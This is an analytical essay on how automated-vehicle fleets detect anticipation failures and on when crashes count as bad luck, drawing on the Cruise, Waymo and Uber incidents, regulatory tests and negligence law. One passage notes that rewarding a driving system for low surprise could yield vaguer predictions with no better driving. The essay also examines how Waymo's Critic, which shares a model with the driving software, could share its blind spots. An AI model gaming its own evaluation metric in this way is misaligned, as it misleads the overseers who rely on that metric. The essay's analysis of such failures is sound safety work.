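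In both events, shorter windows lowered the peaks in the researchers' change-in-belief measure, and longer windows made the peaks begin earlier. A car that kept only its last half second of predictions might therefore record an emergency stop as a series of small changes.

Both standard measures have drawbacks in traffic. A vehicle's position can take any value, so the researchers had to divide the road into small bins to calculate surprisal. Halving the width of small bins adds about 1 bit to every score, although nothing on the road has changed. Surprisal is also above zero even when the most likely outcome happens. The researchers' alternative, Residual Information, is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest predicted probability to the predicted probability of what happened. It is zero for the most likely outcome and doesn't depend on bins.

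Bayesian surprise has a different problem, because it rises whenever new information settles a question. If a car on the motorway has its turn signal on, its driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the signal off. Finding out which is true changes beliefs, but neither outcome should count as surprising. So the researchers designed a measure called Antithesis, which counts only increases in the probability of outcomes that had seemed unlikely. In the two recorded events, Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did.

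These results are a demonstration rather than a test. The researchers chose both events for their surprising manoeuvres, and they don't report how often the measures would peak in ordinary driving or miss dangerous events. They also leave open how to filter out surprises that don't matter, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road.

Engineers usually find near-crashes by searching recordings for moments when two road users came very close, but this also picks up harmless cases, such as a cyclist who deliberately cuts behind a moving car. One suggestion is to require surprise as well, which could filter out many of these cases.

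### Surprising events that are not failures

To calculate surprise, engineers need an observed event and a stored prediction. The calculation doesn't show whether the car should have predicted the event.

In the worked example, suppose the driver ahead brakes hard beside a school crossing where children are waiting, and on another day brakes just as hard on an otherwise empty motorway. If the automated car had given a stop a 1% chance in both cases, the hard braking scores 5.7 bits in each. A careful human driver would have been ready for it at the crossing but probably not on the motorway, so with that driver as the reference model, only the event at the crossing is an anticipation failure. RSS would require the car to leave enough room for hard braking in both places, however unlikely it seemed.

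A car can also fail when surprisal is low. If it predicts a 50% chance that a child will run into the road, keeps its speed, and the child does run out, the surprisal is only 1 bit. The prediction was reasonable, but the driving policy didn't slow the car in response.

Vague predictions lower the surprise score too. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and after one second is 4 metres short of its most likely predicted position. If the prediction was a bell curve, the Residual Information is about 11.5 bits with a standard deviation of 1 metre and 2.9 bits with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Developers who rewarded a system for low surprise could end up with one that makes less precise predictions and drives no better.

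Surprise is still useful for choosing which recordings to review closely, since nobody can watch millions of miles of uneventful driving. Someone then has to judge those recordings against a standard. Surprise can identify only events that the car's own data represent correctly, and a collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how those data can be wrong.

### San Francisco: a misclassified collision

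In the case Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

Cruise filed a recall report with NHTSA that November explaining why the car moved again after hitting the pedestrian. The car detected a collision and stopped, but its collision-detection software classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

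Pulling over after a minor side impact is often sensible because it clears the lane, but it is the wrong response when someone may be under the car. The software detected the event but misidentified it, so it chose a response suited to a different kind of event.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view from the impact until the car's final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. A human reviewer could therefore find the evidence in the recording, but a program that compared the car's predictions with the car's list of nearby objects would have found no pedestrian on that list.

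Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. When events are this rare, a company can't count on seeing several harmless cases before a harmful one.

### Phoenix: two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in a centre turn lane and partly in a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and Waymo reported minor damage and no injuries.

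When Waymo announced a recall in February 2024, it said its cars had incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. A vehicle normally travels roughly the way it is facing, but this one followed the tow truck.

The cars had detected the pickup, so they had observations to compare with their predictions. The mismatch persisted, which suggests that evidence against the prediction was building up before each collision. If a car had predicted that the pickup would turn out of the lane, but it was still there a second later, comparing its position with the stored prediction should have produced a high surprise score. Waymo hasn't published the predictions, so outsiders can't check how early this evidence appeared.

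The second collision also shows how slow it can be to correct a fleet's software. The first collision gave Waymo evidence that its software couldn't handle this pickup, but the second car arrived a few minutes later with the same software. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January, and the recall covered 444 vehicles. Warning nearby cars to keep away from the tow truck would have been faster, but Waymo would first have had to recognise that the collision could happen again.

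### Automated review of driving logs

Companies can look for failures in recorded drives, or logs, without waiting for a collision. A program that reviews a log can take much longer to analyze each second of driving than a monitor in the car can, and it can also use what happened later. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h and, three seconds later, its rear camera records a child walking out from behind the van. The car had no sign of the child as it passed, but a reviewer can use the log to work out where the child must have been and conclude that the car passed too fast.

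According to Waymo's December 2025 description, an automated reviewer called the Critic flags less-than-ideal driving in the logs of its driverless cars. Waymo then generates better alternatives to train its driving software, tests the changes in simulation and uses the Critic again to check that they worked.

Waymo builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving software on the same AI model. This makes it easier to transfer what one learns to the others, but it could also lead to common-cause failures. If the shared model has never learned what a certain hand signal means, the driving software may ignore the signal and the Critic may approve the drive. Reviewing a drive afterwards helps the Critic catch hazards that became visible later, but it helps much less with hazards that the model misinterprets no matter how long it examines them.

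The reviewer also needs a definition of good driving. A program that checks only for collisions, sudden braking and large prediction errors will miss cases where the car breaks a traffic law smoothly and with high confidence.

### Safety performance indicators

Developers can supply the missing standard by writing down in advance what they expect of the fleet. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, developers should attach safety performance indicators to the claims in that argument. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and Schubert and colleagues explain that it is meant to test whether the assumptions behind a claim hold.

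A developer might claim that its software predicts a vehicle's position one second ahead to within 2 metres in 99.9% of cases. The fleet can test this claim without a crash by storing its predictions, comparing them with what happened and counting the errors. If more than 1 prediction in 1,000 misses by over 2 metres, the claim is false and the developer has to revise either the software or the argument.

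If a fleet makes a million predictions in a day, a claim that at most one in 1,000 has a large error allows 1,000 large errors. A single towed pickup might produce 100 of them and go unnoticed in the total. To catch them, the developer would need a narrower claim, perhaps about towed vehicles or repeated errors on the same vehicle, but it may think of one only after the collision.

Schubert and colleagues note that indicators also depend on their input data, so engineers need to know early in the design which quantities the system must provide. For example, a count of failures to stop for pedestrians is misleadingly low if the perception system often misses pedestrians.

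### What crash reports leave out

Regulators get some of their evidence from crash reports. Under a Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Under UN guidelines, manufacturers should also report safety problems that arise in service.

Investigators can use these reports to find patterns across a fleet. In a 2024 investigation of Waymo, NHTSA listed the crash reports it was relying on and set out to look for similarities among the incidents. It planned to examine how the cars responded to traffic signs and signals, and how well they avoided stationary objects.

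Company reports can be incomplete or wrong. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco collision left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, which the company knew. A company that relied entirely on its car's classification of an event could also file a false report in good faith if that classification was wrong.

A duty to report crashes also doesn't cover failures that don't cause a crash. In 2025, for example, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses illegally without hitting anyone, so there was no crash to report.

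### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. All 50 states require other drivers to stop for them, because children may be crossing the road.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives media reports as the reason and lists one incident, with no crash. The car had approached from a side street and stopped, then driven around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely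 happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

School districts had been keeping their own records. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses filmed the violations and the district reported them to the police, according to Education Week (2026). On 24 November 2025, Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the district had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past the bus. Topka asked whether Waymo had a software fix, whether it planned a recall, and whether it would keep its cars off the road when children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested.

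Waymo had found part of the problem itself, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event, which had not led to a citation. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events.

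The cause was a conflict between stopping for school buses and avoiding blocking buses and other priority vehicles, both of which Waymo's cars were designed to do. In August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

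Surprise would probably have been a weak signal here. A car that wrongly expected a bus to pull away would have found it still stationary a few seconds later, but buses often take that long to move. Waymo also stressed that the sensors and the software for avoiding people were fully working throughout. The car could break the law without any component detecting anything abnormal. A clear rule and cameras outside the car exposed the failure.

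Waymo decided on 30 October to install a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of another vehicle's way over remaining stopped for a school bus.

The available counts of the violations differ because they cover different places, periods and types of record.

| Record | Period | Violations |
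|---|---|---|
| Citations that Waymo linked to the software fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Atlanta school district | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin school district | Start of the 2025–26 school year to 5 December 2025 | 20 |
| Austin school district | Start of the same school year to late January 2026 | 23 |

The count in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) implies that the first Atlanta incident happened in May, which raises a question about Waymo's explanation. According to the recall report, the fault appeared only with the August release, so a May incident must have had another cause.

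NHTSA's questions to Waymo could help establish how much the company's own review had missed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Investigators could then compare the car's predictions with what happened, as the Waymo researchers did in their work on surprise.

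Comparing two separate sets of records can show roughly how many violations both missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's log review finds 12 violations, bus cameras record 20, and 8 are on both lists. The log review found 8 of the 20 violations that the cameras recorded, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all violations, there were about 30 in total. The two lists contain 24 different violations, so about six are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the same violations are hard for both methods to find, for example because heavy rain obscured the stop arm.

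### Did the fix work?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). But Austin's school district told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus violations*, that Waymo's twentieth citation there came after the company had announced the fix. More citations followed in January.

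The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed one of the January incidents in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

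This failure looks different from the one Waymo had fixed. The car had stopped, treated the situation as uncertain and requested help, much as a monitor's designer would want, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. A review of only the car's own decisions might have marked the drive as a success, because the car did what the assistant's answer allowed, but the bus's cameras recorded a violation.

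Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, but a careful driver would have waited anyway. When Waymo's safety board decided on the recall in December, it had considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps in judging the overall risk, but it doesn't excuse an individual violation.

NHTSA returned to the question on 6 November 2026, opening a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo had completed the fix, according to the filing quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed, and it has not published the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted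 Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Without that number, "a majority" is hard to interpret. Waymo replaced the faulty software after only about two months of wide use, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight months after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have dropped from 10 to fewer than 4. That would be a substantial improvement, though cars would still be passing stopped school buses.

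Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, because the new school year was more than two months old by then, and Austin alone had documented 19 violations by the same stage a year earlier. However, schools were closed for part of the period, and not every violation leads to a citation. For example, the first event that Waymo traced to the faulty software did not lead to one. A better measure would be how often Waymo cars drove past the stopped school buses they encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered.

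## Are unanticipated events failures or bad luck?

The law on stopped school buses is clear, so Waymo could hardly blame its cars' violations on bad luck. Other incidents leave more room for that defence. Cruise presented the dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco as an unforeseeable freak event, and a company could say much the same about a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The argument has four steps:

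1. No driver can allow for everything that might happen and still make progress.
2. A driver therefore answers only for what they could reasonably have anticipated.
3. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated this event.
4. The event was therefore bad luck and not a failure.

The first step is hard to deny. RSS, for example, lets a car assume limits on the speed of people it can't see, because otherwise it could never pull out of a side road. Dietterich's claim that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world also supports this step. The second step roughly matches how we already judge human drivers. The third is a claim about one particular event, and a company can make it far too easily.

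### Causing an accident and being in one

David Manheim made a strong version of the argument in the 2024 post that Dietterich was answering. People call someone a safe driver if they drive defensively, even though another car could still crash into them. Where many people share a road, Manheim argues, safety means that a driver's own behaviour doesn't cause harm, not that nobody gets hurt. If somebody maliciously removes a stop sign, we don't blame the driver who then fails to stop, and Manheim would treat an automated car the same way. He adds that if safety required that no damage occur around a system, the system would need enough power to control everybody else.

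Manheim had written that cars obeying RSS would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong, provided that other road users followed the rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum where Manheim published the post, objected that the road might be slippery, or the software might misread the road layout while every sensor worked. Manheim agreed that he should have written "cause" instead of "have" and changed the sentence. He also added exceptions for lightning, meteors, and pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing.

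Before Manheim made this change, Habryka had already called "causing" a confusing word. He thought a car could drive recklessly among pedestrians and still obey the model, if the model's assumptions about pedestrians were wrong. Manheim pointed out that RSS requires caution around pedestrians on residential streets. This partly answers the charge of recklessness, but Habryka is right that the word is confusing. If a regulator assumes that hidden children move slowly and a car hits a child who runs out fast, the car didn't "cause" the collision, because it kept to the assumption. "Cause" here means breaking the model's rules, so it can't be used to judge whether those rules allow for enough of what pedestrians might do.

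Another commenter asked who causes what in a series of crashes. Someone who sabotages a stop sign or pours oil on the road is at fault. But the oil might have come from a lorry that tipped over, and its driver may or may not be to blame. Ice is a harder case because nobody causes the weather, though the city could have salted the road earlier. The commenter then considered blaming the car whenever it could have avoided the crash by acting differently, but found that this standard would put too much blame on the car. Even at the sabotaged junction, a very cautious car might have detected that the place looked dangerous.

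The car may behave identically in all of these crashes, so finding someone else to blame, such as a saboteur, tells us little about how well it drove. The information available to the car matters more. It has almost no warning of fresh oil on a dry summer road, but a temperature near freezing gives it plenty of warning that the road may be slippery.

### The official test

Regulators use a more practical version of the argument. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a framework document on automated vehicles in June 2019, according to slides by Guichard (2020). CLEPA's *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles of level 3 and higher* quotes its requirement that these vehicles not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" accidents involving injury or death. UN Regulation 157 applies the same test to collisions involving automated lane keeping systems. A European Commission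 text uses "rationally" instead of "reasonably".

These documents leave "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" open to interpretation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) makes both terms measurable. It calls a situation reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of encountering it is above a chosen threshold, and a collision preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid it. A collision can have both properties, only one of them, or neither.

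| Event | Foreseeable? | Preventable? | If the car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes in slow traffic. | Yes | Yes | The car fails the test. |
| A much slower vehicle swerves in just ahead. | Yes | No | The test excuses the car. |
| A light aircraft lands on the motorway 300 metres ahead. | No | Yes | The test excuses the car. |
| The road collapses right in front of the car. | No | No | The test excuses the car. |

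The test counts an event as a failure only if it was both foreseeable and preventable, and the aircraft example shows a flaw in that wording. Few drivers have ever thought about an aircraft landing on a motorway, but any of them would brake for one. At 30 m/s, a car that reacts within a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 105 metres. A car that drove into the aircraft would plainly have failed, but the test excuses it because the landing was not foreseeable. The bad-luck argument has the same flaw, because it covers only the failure to anticipate something and not the failure to react once it is in view.

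ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, lists the scenarios it treats as foreseeable. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains that the standard grew out of a joint effort by Japanese car makers. The standard builds scenarios by combining things that can go wrong in perception, planning and control. Twenty-four of the scenarios cover disturbances by other traffic on highways. In these, a car should avoid a collision or, if it can't, keep the accident as minor as possible.

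Engineers can consult such a list before a crash, which is a big advantage over arguing about foreseeability afterwards. But the 24 scenarios assume all vehicles behave reasonably, so they leave out reversing and U-turns, which drivers sometimes do after missing an exit. If an automated car hit a vehicle reversing along the hard shoulder, its maker could say the scenario wasn't on the list, but that wouldn't make the event unforeseeable.

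### How rare is unforeseeable?

De Gelder and Op den Camp's threshold is a rate per hour of driving. Engineers use recorded traffic to estimate how often a type of event, such as a cut-in, happens. They then look for a range of gaps, speeds and other values that leaves out only the rarest cases. If cut-ins happen *n* times an hour and a share *P* of them falls within the range, then *n*(1 − *P*) must equal the threshold, ε. Anything within the range is reasonably foreseeable.

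Suppose there are five cut-ins an hour and the threshold is one event per 1,000 hours. The range has to include all but 1 cut-in in 5,000. Some earlier methods instead cover a fixed share of events, such as 99%. That would make one cut-in "unforeseeable" every 20 hours, even though regular motorway commuters would encounter such cut-ins often.

Even under a seemingly stricter threshold of one per 1,000 hours, an event that is rare for one driver can be routine for a company. Someone who drives an hour a day would meet such a cut-in about once every three years. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would meet ten of them daily, so the company could hardly claim that a resulting crash was unforeseeable.

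The rarest events also leave the fewest recordings. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose two methods, both of which extrapolate from existing recordings. One draws a small bell curve around every recorded event and adds the curves together, and the other fits a standard mathematical curve to only the most extreme recordings. They note that Waymo also tests its cars on invented scenarios that it considers foreseeable, even though these may never have occurred in its driving data. An event that is missing from the data can therefore still be foreseeable.

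Several ranges usually satisfy the equation. One engineer might exclude the shortest gaps and another the highest closing speeds, and both would meet the threshold. But the same crash could count as foreseeable under one range and as bad luck under the other.

This method also treats preventability as a matter of degree. The simulated human varies from run to run and might avoid a collision in a certain cut-in 70 times in 100. But in the tests by Mattas and colleagues, each driver model either crashed or didn't. A probability is more realistic, but someone then has to decide whether 70% counts as preventable.

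### Why the car cannot set the standard

A car's stored predictions can prove that its software did not anticipate an event. Whether anyone could reasonably have anticipated it depends on what a good driver would have allowed for, which evidence about the software cannot establish.

An anticipation failure is an event that the car did not predict but that the reference model counts as foreseeable. If the car's own model were the reference, no event could meet this definition, and every unanticipated event would count as bad luck. A monitor for anticipation failures that never raised an alarm would then have no misses or false alarms, so self-detection would be perfect by definition.

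Counting unanticipated events as bad luck would also reward poor predictions. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the woman's crossing was unforeseeable according to its model. A driver who was watching the road could have stopped for her. If developers removed still more from such a model, more events would count as bad luck, and the number of failures would not rise.

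The standard must therefore come from outside the driving system. It could be the behaviour of a careful human driver, a regulator's list of assumptions, or rates measured in ordinary traffic. The company that makes the system can also supply the standard, and in practice will supply some of it. In slides on certifying automated vehicles, Balcombe (2020) favours a common international database of scenarios but suggests that manufacturers may first have to develop their own. Some of these scenarios come from accident data, which help with dangers that have already hurt people but much less with new ones.

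The UN forum has since adopted global rules that require fully automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance saying manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that standard, taking account of national differences. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two acceptable approaches, one comparing the system with a reference driver and the other examining its behaviour.

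Asking manufacturers to explain themselves seems sensible as long as an authority can reject the explanation, because manufacturers benefit from a narrow view of what is foreseeable. The commenter who raised the oil and the ice also quoted a document in which the developers of RSS hoped that a common "safety seal" would protect manufacturers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability assignment". That is a legitimate business aim, but it is also a good reason to have someone else check the assumptions.

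### Rare surprises as a class

Philip Koopman has long warned that rare events on the road have a heavy tail. Each kind is very rare, but there are so many kinds that a car meets one fairly often. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet a surprise every 1,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet 2,000 a week, but would see any given kind only about once every five weeks. If its engineers fixed 100 kinds, they would remove only 1% of the surprises.

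A developer who can't foresee a particular event can still expect such events to keep happening. This weakens the third step considerably, because many precautions work even if nobody predicted the specific event. For example, a car can slow down when objects move in ways it didn't predict and keep its distance from something it can't classify.

But if the class of events is broad enough, this argument makes every crash an anticipation failure, because "something surprising will happen today" is always foreseeable. Conversely, any event becomes unforeseeable if we describe it in enough detail. Nobody would have predicted that a tow truck in Phoenix would pull that pickup backwards at that angle, partly in a turn lane, but plenty of people would have predicted that a towed vehicle may not travel in the direction it faces. The useful description is general enough to occur to a careful driver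 and specific enough to call for a precaution, which here means watching the tow truck.

Courts have faced the same problem. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell in and exploded, and one boy was badly burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable and the exact way they happened didn't matter. On this reasoning, a company can't escape responsibility by showing that the details of a crash were unique.

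### Closed freeways in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Frequency is another check on claims of bad luck, because chance alone shouldn't keep producing the same outcome. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 robotaxis because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a local couple's account of a Waymo car speeding through such a zone.

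Suppose careful human drivers covering the same miles would have made 3 such entries on average. This figure is hypothetical, because nobody has published a real one. If entries are independent and λ is the expected number, the probability of exactly *k* entries is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!. With λ = 3, the probability of 13 or more entries is about 16 in a million, so bad luck would be a very poor explanation of the fleet's record.

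However, the entries don't look independent. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, and all the cars ran closely related software. If we instead count each date as one episode, Waymo had three episodes, averaging 4.3 entries each. If careful drivers' mistakes also came in groups of that size, their expected 3 entries would amount to about 0.7 episodes. The chance of three or more episodes would then be about 3%, some 2,000 times higher than if the entries were independent.

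| Entries expected from careful drivers | Chance of 13 or more, if independent | Chance of three or more episodes, if grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0016% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 10 | 21% | 41% |

The result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured, and just as heavily on how the events are grouped. The count of 13 is a minimum, because NHTSA records that Waymo also considered "other events" but doesn't give their number. The test also has a selection effect, since we chose this kind of mistake because it was frequent enough to cause a recall. Waymo's cars can make hundreds of kinds of mistake, and a few will look unusually common by chance.

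However, the grouping does little to support the bad-luck argument. Human drivers don't share software, so several of them would drive into the same closure mainly when something at the site misled them, such as missing cones. If many human drivers also entered the Bay Area lanes on 18 May, the markings were probably poor, but if only the seven Waymo cars did, their shared software made the same mistake in each car. We would learn more from the number of human drivers who entered these zones than from refining the probabilities.

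Even strong evidence about a fleet can't show whether a single event was a failure or bad luck. If we expected 3 entries from careful drivers and the fleet made 13, about ten are excess, but the total doesn't show which ones. For example, the wind might have knocked over the sign before one of the Phoenix entries. A fleet's good overall record doesn't excuse an individual mistake either, as Koopman and Widen argue about liability.

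To judge one entry, investigators need to know what was visible from that car. According to the report, the Phoenix zones were planned in advance and had closure signs, while the Bay Area cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Marked roadworks are common on freeways. Unless the signs and cones were badly placed, almost any driver would have anticipated the closures that the software didn't, so the third step of the argument fails for these entries.

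Waymo's remedy also fits Koopman's point about preparing for a whole class of events. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may already be inside one, which helps even if the car missed the signs for a reason nobody anticipated.

### When a foreseeable risk may be ignored

Negligence law also provides a counterexample to the second step. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman on the road outside. Balls had left the ground about six times in roughly 30 years, so the club could foresee another. The House of Lords still found the club not negligent, because the chance of injuring someone was so small. A person can therefore anticipate an event and do nothing about it without being at fault.

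American courts often express the balance with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that slowing down beside a row of parked cars takes five seconds, worth 2.5 cents at $18 an hour, and that it could prevent a loss of $10 million. Slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents that loss more than once in 400 million passes.

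No individual driver would learn about something so rare from experience, and neither would most fleets. A frequency threshold like De Gelder and Op den Camp's could easily class it as unforeseeable, because their equation has no term for how bad the harm would be or how easily it could be avoided. The threshold should be lower for an event that could kill a child than for one that could break a wing mirror. People who call such events bad luck usually overlook severity and avoidability, and conclude from rarity alone that nobody is at fault.

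### Judging after the fact

Everyone who reviews a crash knows that it happened, and this makes it look more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in judgments of negligence in 1995. About a quarter of the people who considered a flood precaution before any flood thought that a city should pay for it. In another group, who read that a flood had occurred, more than half found the city negligent for not having paid.

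Hindsight bias is the best reason to take the bad-luck argument seriously. Events seem more foreseeable after they happen, so a company that says it couldn't have foreseen one will sometimes be right. The bias also applies to the construction zones, since driving into them seems obviously avoidable now.

Automated cars record the scene, which allows a partial remedy for hindsight that is rarely available for human drivers. An investigator can cut the recording just before the event, mix it with recordings in which nothing happened, and ask reviewers what a careful driver should allow for in each. If most reviewers say the driver should slow down for a row of parked cars, whether or not the recording led to an event, hindsight doesn't explain their answer. Reviewers should see the camera pictures rather than the software's list of objects, because the list would leave out anything the software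 missed, such as a closure sign.

What people can anticipate also changes over time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two hospital patients who were paralysed after spinal injections in 1947. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers, but held that the hospital was not negligent because nobody knew of this danger in 1947. Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", but added that a hospital that carried on in the same way after the danger became known could expect to be found negligent.

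The same reasoning applies to a fleet with shared software. The first entry into a closed zone might have been excusable if the site was confusing enough. The five entries eight days later are harder to excuse, though Waymo's field safety committee began its review only on 20 April, the day after they happened. By 18 May the company knew its cars could miss freeway closures. It had restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures against the problem, and seven more cars still drove into closed lanes. Those measures may not have covered cones beside an open lane, which are a different cue from a sign on a ramp, but the claim that nobody could have anticipated the problem is much weaker once it has already happened.

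### Moral luck

The argument also assumes that an event is either bad luck or a failure. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel questioned this kind of assumption in 1976, in papers both called *Moral Luck*.

Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Because he did it, the driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander won't. Other people will try to console him by saying, correctly, that he couldn't have helped it, but they would think less of him if he accepted this at once and drove on untroubled. A car has no such feelings, but Williams's point carries over to the company that operates it. Even if a crash was bad luck and the company is blameless, it still has obligations to an injured child and reasons to find out exactly what happened. Companies therefore shouldn't close an investigation on the grounds that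 a crash was bad luck.

Nagel then supposes that the driver has been slightly careless and hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs out and the driver hits the child because of the brakes, he will blame himself terribly. If no child appears, he has little to reproach himself with, though he has been just as careless. The driver can't control whether a child runs out, yet it greatly affects how we judge him. Nagel doesn't think this is easy to resolve, since we also believe that people shouldn't be blamed for what they can't control.

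Bad luck and failure are easier to separate when the car is automated. If a car with worn brakes hits a child who appears in front of it, the child's appearance is bad luck and the worn brakes are a failure that was present on every earlier trip. Proving that the child's appearance was bad luck therefore doesn't clear the company of the failure. An investigator should judge the driving as if the outcome were still unknown.

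### When the argument works

An unanticipated event counts as bad luck if a standard from outside the system would not have required the car to allow for it, even as part of a broader category of events that a careful driver would have had in mind. The car must also have been driving acceptably before the event and have reacted properly afterwards. If a sinkhole opens under a robotaxi on a dry road, at a speed any careful driver would choose, the crash is bad luck even though the car's model did not include sinkholes.

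In the San Francisco dragging, the argument may apply to the first few moments, because a careful driver might not have expected another vehicle to throw a pedestrian into their lane. It can't apply to what came next, because the car had already stopped and the surprise was over. It also doesn't apply to the Phoenix pickup, at least if the tow truck was in view, since a driver who could see the truck would have expected the pickup to follow it. Nor does it apply to the flood in San Antonio, where the car had detected the water before driving into it.

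The Santa Monica collision is harder to classify. Children do run out from queues of cars outside schools, so Waymo couldn't call the girl's appearance unforeseeable. But drivers can't crawl past every parked car, and the argument's first step allows for that. To judge whether 17 mph was slow enough to allow for a child, we would need to know how slowly a careful driver would have passed that queue, and nobody has measured that.
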